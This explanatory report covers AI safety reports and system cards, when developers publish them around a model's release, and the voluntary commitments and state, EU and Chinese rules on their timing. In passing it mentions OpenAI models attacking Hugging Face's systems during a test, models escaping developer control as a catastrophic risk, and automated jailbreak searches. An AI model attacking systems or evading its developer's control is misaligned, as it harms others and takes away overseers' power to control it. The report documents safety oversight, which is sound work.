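# Safety reports at AI model release: when they are published and what they contain

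## What is a safety report for an AI model, and what counts as its release?

A safety report is a public document in which the developer of an AI model describes how it tested the model for danger, gives the results, and explains why it judged release acceptable. Most leading AI companies now publish these reports, under several names, and some are hundreds of pages long.

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use. That day, subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use them in ChatGPT Work and in the coding tool Codex, and software developers could use them through the API, which lets other programs send requests to models on OpenAI's servers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is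 mostly about coding, office work and price, with a section on safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated the same day, gives a fuller account, with chapters on training data, the company's internal use of the models, their biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and the protections around them. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological misuse, examined Astra before the launch and published its findings on 2 December in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

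### The vocabulary

These documents have no settled name. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, call them model reports and treat "model card" and "system card" as synonyms. Strictly, a model card is a short document on a model's intended use, test results and limits, while a system card is longer and also covers the safeguards and the product around the model, but usage is looser. OpenAI's index page, *Deployment safety*, lists model cards, system cards and addenda together, with GPT-6.1 Terra listed as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews these documents at length. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, he described a document from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as a "200+ page model card", although the post's headline called it a system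 card.

A safety report on a single model is usually based on the developer's safety framework, its standing policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches Critical for hacking if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level. Both GPT-6.2 models also reach it, according to passages from their card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Both also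 meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra meets it for AI self-improvement, the ability to advance AI research.

To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether it could help someone cause severe harm. A typical one is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. The baseline for human experts is 21.6%, and an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from that score because it wanted to measure what the model knows rather than what it will tell a customer. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, with tools, extra computing time or fewer refusals. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Testers therefore like to have a helpful-only version,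 a copy of the model without trained refusals. SecureBio had a similar "railfree" variant with all its biological safeguards removed. A slower and more direct method is the uplift trial, a controlled experiment that compares how well people do a risky task with and without the model.

Safeguards are measures that reduce harmful use: refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and limits on who gets access. In red-teaming, people or programs test these safeguards by trying to make the model behave harmfully, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many topics.

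A risk report is a periodic account of the risk across a developer's models and is not tied to any one release. Anthropic issued one in August 2026, and Mowshowitz, on Don't Worry About the Vase, called it highly relevant to the card for Claude Fable 5.1.

### From model cards to system cards

Safety reports began as model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a paper that they circulated in 2018 and published in 2019. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes the model card as a document with fixed headings for intended use, performance measures, factors that affect accuracy and, at the end, a vaguely defined "ethical considerations". The format became common after Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models for download, adopted it. Its main readers were engineers who wanted to build the model into their own systems. Puhlfürß and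 colleagues compared ten published cards, and three earlier studies of such cards, with 26 guidelines on AI ethics. They found that developers wrote mainly about capability and reliability, and rarely about defences against attack or measures to limit harm.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card. The argument for system cards was that risk arises along the whole chain from data to model to product. The paper compares a model to an engine, which needs a car built around it, so documenting only the engine leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. Meta's own 22 system cards mainly explain, in plain language, how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use the name for a long technical account of the tests on a new model. Google has kept the name "model card" for its documents, and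 Microsoft calls its own "Transparency Notes".

The biggest change in these documents since 2019 has been their length. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 recent model and system cards and their supporting pages, which totaled about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages. Campsie and colleagues also found that the documents serve different purposes. Some are largely tables of capability benchmarks, while others devote more space to safety tests and the decision to deploy. No model in the Grok series had come with an extensive card until Grok 4.6.

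The documents also change after publication. OpenAI dated the GPT-6 Astra card 3 September 2026. By the end of that month, it had revised parts of the section on alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and added appendices on two more models and a new product. Anthropic published corrections, most of them trivial, to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) two days after the date on the cover. The card a reader opens today may therefore differ from the one online on release day, and only a change log or an archived copy will show what changed.

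### The stages at which a model reaches people

A developer's own staff use a new model first, sometimes well before it is announced, and this internal use has its own risks. In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test. Afterwards, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted them for an initial period before letting more staff use them as coding agents. The GPT-6 Astra card describes these arrangements, but it was published after internal use had begun.

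Selected partners often get access next. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and published a preview system card the same day. It said the US government had asked it to limit access. OpenAI promised an updated card for general availability, when anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. The main addition at the front of the card was a warning that the new safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before and would hinder some innocent users.

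If OpenAI had held back its safety report until July, the general public would still have received GPT-5.6 with a report, but the partners would have worked with the model for thirteen days without one. The internal testing before June took place without a report in either case.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows that "release" can mean either first access for some customers or broad availability. OpenAI's card of 3 September begins "Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra". On the same day, Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described a launch in phases. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model went first to customers in the Daybreak programme, with broad availability to follow. The card was therefore published when the first customers got access, before the model was broadly available.

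One model can also be at two stages of release at once. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations must apply for Mythos, and *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it comes without those safeguards. A test of how well Fable's safeguards work therefore does not show what a Mythos customer can do.

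It is sensible to date a model's release to the first day the general public can use or download it, even if the developer calls it a preview. A preview for chosen partners does not count. Preview labels are unreliable. Digital Matters' blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes the models as "in preview" in ChatGPT Work and Codex but live in the API, a distinction that Rojas does not make. The difference hardly matters here, because the programmer Simon Willison was already writing about the models' API access on launch day, in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), and had added support for them to his own software. A promise or law that tells developers to publish "at release" may refer to a different moment.

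### Why downloadable weights are different

Everything so far concerns API models, which users access through the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them.

The owner of an API model can change it overnight or switch it off. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company had to suspend access to both models after a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. Gangwar also mentions that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. The card stayed online during the suspension. By 24 July, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as its most capable general-access model in its *System Card*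 for Claude Opus 5 (2026).

A developer cannot do this with weights that people have already downloaded. It can delete the download page, but the copies remain, and anyone who has one can train the model to stop refusing requests. Filters offer even less protection because they run on the developer's servers, so a private copy runs without them.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest how much those filters can matter. One test measures whether a model will help get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Astra refused every request with the full set of production safeguards, but an early variant refused only 2.1% of them with the biological filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. For an API model, the low refusal rate was a weakness in a second line of defence, and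 OpenAI fixed it before launch. If OpenAI had released the early variant for download, people could have run it without the filters, and OpenAI could not have fixed their copies.

The timing of a safety report therefore matters more for open-weight models. If a report on an API model comes late, the developer can still tighten a filter or withdraw the model, whereas a late report on an open-weight model can mainly warn people and help the developer do better with the next one.

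### Tested, tested in time, published in time

People often confuse three claims: that someone tested a model, that the testing happened before release, and that the results were public by release.

SecureBio finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release but published its report fifteen days afterward. By its own account, it received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the public could use the model. The testing changed the product. Until SecureBio published its report, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's system card, which is dated the day of the launch.

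Critics and developers can both confuse testing a model with publishing the results. A developer that publishes a month late may have done all its testing before release, so critics who write that it "released an untested model" are claiming more than they know. A developer that says it "tested extensively before release" may not have published the results. Anthropic calls the contents of the Opus 5 card "pre-deployment evaluations", so readers have the company's word that the tests came before release. Many documents are less explicit. On 3 August 2026, for instance, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model that it trains to attack other models, to its GPT-5.6 card. The note gives the date of the addition but not of the tests, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI had those results when it published the card on 9 July.

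The phrase "tested before release" doesn't specify exactly what was tested. Developers keep adjusting a model until launch, and a test applies to one checkpoint (a saved version from a particular point in training) with one set of safeguards switched on. For example, SecureBio measured refusal rates of both 2.1% and 100% in pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

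## What have developers promised, or what must they publish by law, and by when?

In the United States, companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish safety reports, but the promises set no deadline. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest companies to publish the report by the time the model reaches its first outside users. New York and Illinois have copied most of that law, and their versions take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union and China also require developers to document their safety work, but there the full document goes to officials.

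### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments explicitly target frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments. In the sixth, the companies promised a safety report for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities), the weaknesses that affect what the model is suitable for, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

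The least clear part of the commitments is which models they cover. They apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every leading model of 2026 is covered. If it means the day of release, a company has to publish a report only when its model is more powerful than every other model on the market, so a company that is always second never has to. The list of 2023 models supports the first reading. The text doesn't define "significant" either. Companies also have to disclose dangerous capability results only to the extent that this is "responsible", which they judge for themselves.

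Under the document's opening principles, companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public, and that duty includes publishing the results of risk assessments. Critics can therefore argue that a report published after launch is late. A company can reply that the sixth commitment, which covers reports, sets no deadline. The critics seem closer to the purpose of the text, but the company's reply is hard to refute from the wording.

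The companies also said they intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A developer might now argue that state law has replaced the commitments, but that argument is weak for bias and fairness, which the 2023 commitments cover and the new state laws on frontier models don't.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a second set of promises. The sixteen included the seven companies from 2023, along with xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same title (2024).

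Under the Seoul text, companies must assess a model's risks before deploying it, but it sets no such order for publishing. Its only dated promise was a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The companies affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promised "public transparency" about how they assess risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which each company judges for itself. They must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all", so a company can keep this promise by disclosing that no outsiders took part.

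The Seoul commitments also define a frontier model differently from the 2023 White House commitments. They define it as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Seoul commitments therefore cover a model that only equals the most advanced ones, while the White House commitments, on the narrow reading, do not.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), critics said the company had broken both promises, along with a voluntary code that the G7 countries had drawn up in October 2023. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". In effect, it accepted that it owed a report, and claimed that it had kept the promise to test and would keep the promise to publish later. Neither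 text sets a publication date, so nobody could show from the wording that Google was wrong. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept stumbling, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk".

### California's SB 53

California's governor approved such a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also contains the full text.

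The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the serious duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers.

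Every frontier developer must publish what the statute calls a transparency report. The basic version is thin. It has to give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer could fit all of this on a postcard, and none of it concerns safety testing. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

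- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework.

A system card or model card that contains this information satisfies the law, so companies that already published long cards had little to add.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm and a biased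 hiring tool, so a developer can omit both from its report and still comply fully.

### When the California deadline falls

The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Under the statute, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software, unless the third party gets the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

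This deadline comes before general release. For instance, the trusted partners who got GPT-5.6 early were third parties. If they were given the model to use, and not mainly to evaluate, the report was due on the first day of the preview, when OpenAI did publish its preview card. For GPT-6 Astra's phased launch, the deadline is the date of first customer access. Use by the developer's own staff does not count as deployment, however long it lasts. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them.

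The law counts letting others modify or copy a model as deployment, so it also covers open-weight models. It gives them no exemption or separate deadline.

A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The statute doesn't define that phrase. It requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial enough, so these companies set their own test for when a new report is due. Because developers update models every few weeks, this may be the most important gap in the law. The law also imposes no general duty to revise a report when later tests find something new about the same model.

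### What a developer may leave out, and what it risks

A developer may redact a report to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is stricter than the exceptions in the voluntary promises, but it doesn't cover what a developer leaves out when summarizing. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer could reduce a fifty-page assessment to two sentences without having to explain the omissions.

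The law requires each large developer to publish a framework and follow it. It doesn't prescribe any particular test, require outside evaluators or set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. But a company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework, or releases a model it should have held back under that framework, even if no harm follows.

Tying the law to a company's own document gives that document some force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, because it is much harder to catch a developer breaking a vague threshold than a precise one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report from a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent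 audits or a clear account of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous level. According to the index, some of the companies cited their competitors, and the timing doesn't show that the law caused the changes.

SB 53 allows such changes. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the law does not define this phrase either.

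The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a compliant report, failing to report a critical safety incident, breaking its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith and reasonable at the time is exempt. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a report with three missing summaries is one violation or three. A smaller frontier developer must publish the basic facts but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

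### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of deployment, and list of contents for the report. A company that only hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

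New York's law differs from California's mostly in supervision. An office inside New York's Department of Financial Services runs the law. A large developer must file a statement there about its ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and help pay the office's costs. Without that statement, it can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can write rules and consider additional publication requirements, so New York could require more than California without passing a new law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The framework must also describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk topic, whereas California requires only a description of its approach. The words "in detail" would give New York's attorney general a basis for arguing against a framework that was mostly generalities.

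The final version of the RAISE Act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, and it lowered the fines (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to restore third-party verification of compliance (New York State Senate, 2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish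 a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and its own framework, which is different from testing the model. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its framework lists and reported the results accurately, even if the tests were too weak to reveal much.

Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, which would make it much easier to compare reports across companies. Fines match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the state filing and whistleblower provisions, and a year later for the framework and audit duties. The clause on transparency reports has no separate start date, so on its face it applies from 2027, even though it requires large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework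 that Illinois won't require until 2028. This probably won't matter in practice, since California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. That seems right for the report itself. A company can satisfy all three laws by publishing one document on one day, provided it uses the file format Illinois requires.

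### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Its signatories write a Model Report that describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

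This document is more detailed than any that state law requires, and it is mainly for the European Commission's AI Office. The office should have it by the time the developer places the model on the EU market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive material from it. The absence of a European report online therefore doesn't show that the developer failed to write one. The Code also has rules on how much time outside testers should get, which the later section on outside testing covers.

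The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

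China's rules apply to services rather than to models as such. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of shaping public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, companies do this before launch, through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The supporting technical standard covers the training data and samples of the model's answers. Most of the risks it lists concern content, such as political material, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the filing but not their assessments.

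A Chinese model can go through official review before launch and still reach users without a public safety report. The AI Safety Index found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu). It attributed their ratings on this point largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Deadline relative to release | Required content | Audience | Sanction |
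|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Signatories, for models beyond the "current" frontier | None stated | Safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks, adversarial tests | Public | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Signatories, for models at or beyond the most advanced level | Assess risk before deployment; no date for publishing | How the company carries out its risk process; any role for outsiders | Public, with sensitive detail to governments | None |
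| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Before or at first outside use | Basic facts; risk summaries if revenue is above $500 million | Public | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California | As California | Public, plus an ownership filing with the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
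| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As California | As California | As California, with machine-readable summaries; yearly audit from 2028 | Public, including a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | By EU market launch, with a short extension possible | Full Model Report | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Fines under the AI Act |
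| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services that can shape opinion | Before public launch, in practice | Security assessment and filing | Regulator; public list of names | Correction orders, suspension of service |

### One release under these rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On 1 March 2027 it opens the model to twenty business customers in the United States and Germany. On 5 April anyone can sign up. On 1 June it replaces the model with a version that has had more training.

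The American report is due on 1 March, because the twenty customers are third parties who want the model for their own work. It must contain the basic facts and the four summaries, and the company must already have filed its statements with New York and Illinois. The company should also send its Model Report to the EU's AI Office by 1 March, or an interim version if it needs the extra days. Nothing new is due on 5 April if the model is the same, although most people would call that day the release. What is due on 1 June depends on whether the company's own framework treats the extra training as a substantial modification. If the company had signed the White House commitments, it would also have committed to publishing a report for the April release, with no set deadline.

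Small changes in the facts would change what the company must publish and when. If the twenty customers were only evaluating the model, the state deadline would move to 5 April. If revenue were $80 million, the company would have to publish only the basic facts and would face no state fine for failing to. If it had trained the model on 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, none of the three state laws would apply, but the European rules still would. Outsiders would struggle to check the number of operations because developers often keep training compute secret. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions, whether outsiders can verify which companies meet them.

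If the company published a month late, and each state treated this as one first violation, the fines would total at most $3 million, or 0.15% of its revenue. Fines that small are unlikely to change a launch date. Bad publicity, or the prospect of a state investigator asking for the unredacted files, might have more influence.

### Disputes and enforcement up to December 2026

The clearest public dispute under SB 53 concerns OpenAI's Astra releases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed the releases might have broken the law. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control (a model escaping human direction), but the group said the company hadn't done so.

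The allegation fits the statute well. Evading a developer's control is one of the catastrophic risks listed in it, and a large developer must follow its own framework and summarise the assessments made under it. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what its framework promised and whether anything it published fulfils that promise. In OpenAI's favour, its GPT-6 Astra card has a section on alignment and describes the tests required before internal use, but test results may still fall short of an assessment of how likely the model is to escape control and how bad that would be. Only the Attorney General can take the question to court under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't do so.

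California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), concerns cybersecurity incidents and alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions accusations of deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and can cover a company's internal conduct before any release. The suit is mainly about how OpenAI tested its models, so a win for the state wouldn't necessarily settle how complete a safety report has to be or when it must appear.

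The federal government has done more to control access to models than to require developers to publish reports. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that let the Commerce Department's AI safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major models before release. These agreements gave the public no right to a report. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the AI Safety Index. Anthropic had already published its card for Fable 5. Complying with a state publication law doesn't protect a model from such an order.

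Federal law could also displace the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. A new computing threshold could extend the law to more models or exempt some it now covers, but the legislature would have to make the change.

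## Is the safety report available on the day the model is released?

By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were usually publishing a safety report alongside each new flagship model. Publication was less consistent in 2025, when Google and OpenAI each published a report about three weeks late and xAI released Grok 4 without one. Developers still release some models without a separate report, often because they see the model as a variant of one they have already covered.

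### How to measure the delay

The delay is the number of days from when the general public could first use a model to when the developer first published safety results for it. It is zero if both happened on the same day and negative if the results came first. People can dispute both dates, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, under an experimental label that it soon changed to "preview". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, noted that people could use the preview through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits, and that Google was also offering the model widely to American college students. On 2 April a spokesperson said that a report was coming, but Nolan and Kahn found a week later that Google had still not published one. On 16 April Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5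 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a "detailed technical report" once the 2.5 series was generally available. General availability came on 17 June, and Google dated the technical report the same day.

| Starting date | Short card (16 April) | Full technical report (17 June) |
|---|---|---|
| First public access, 25 March | 22 days late | 84 days late |
| General availability, 17 June | 62 days early | Same day |

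The report could accurately be called 84 days late by a critic or 62 days early by Google, depending on which dates they compared. The fairest figure is a delay of 22 days, because students and hobbyists were using the model from March, whatever Google called the release, and the April card contained some safety results.

But the April card contained little. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming for bioweapon instructions. Google said in the card that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would follow, "including one coming soon", but had removed that sentence from an updated version by 9 May. When the Future of Life Institute compared the companies' reports for its July 2025 index, the Gemini card had 17 pages, eight of them on biological, hacking and other severe risks.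 Google still called the model a preview in that version, so it had probably added the new results before 17 June. The results on weapons and hacking therefore came more than 22 days after release, and probably fewer than 84. If Google dropped the sentence in May because the results were now in the card, they came within 45 days.

Bankston thought the thin card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before release. Alternatively, he said, Google might have finished but adopted a new policy of holding back results until every user had the model. The second explanation fits better with Google's statement that it had completed its tests, including what it called "assurance evaluations", before release, and with the technical report's publication on the day of general availability. But publication dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

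### Eighteen releases compared

The table below covers eighteen API model releases from 2025 and 2026. It is weighted towards leading models and releases that people argued about, so the share of late or missing reports in it is not an estimate for the whole industry.

Many of the Google dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that mostly gives the date of each card's latest update. A card last updated on release day must have been online by then, but a later date doesn't prove that the card was late. For example, the index gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first card appeared ten weeks earlier. For Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of trading cards based on 28 of these documents, gives only the month.

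| Model | Developer | First public access | First safety results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No report; OpenAI said it planned none | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 days |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 days |
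| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | No report of its own | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | No report of its own | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | No report of its own | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 days |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August 2026 | August 2026 | Less than a month |
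| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | In phases from 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days or less |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | September 2026 | Less than a month |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 12 October 2026 | No report found | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November 2026 | No report found | Unknown |

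Failing to find a safety report is weak evidence that none exists. The Free Systems collection has no report for Muse Wonder, but it also has none for GPT-6.2 Astra, which certainly has a system card. The collection does include cards for three other Meta models from August and September 2026, so Meta was publishing them shortly before Muse Wonder came out.

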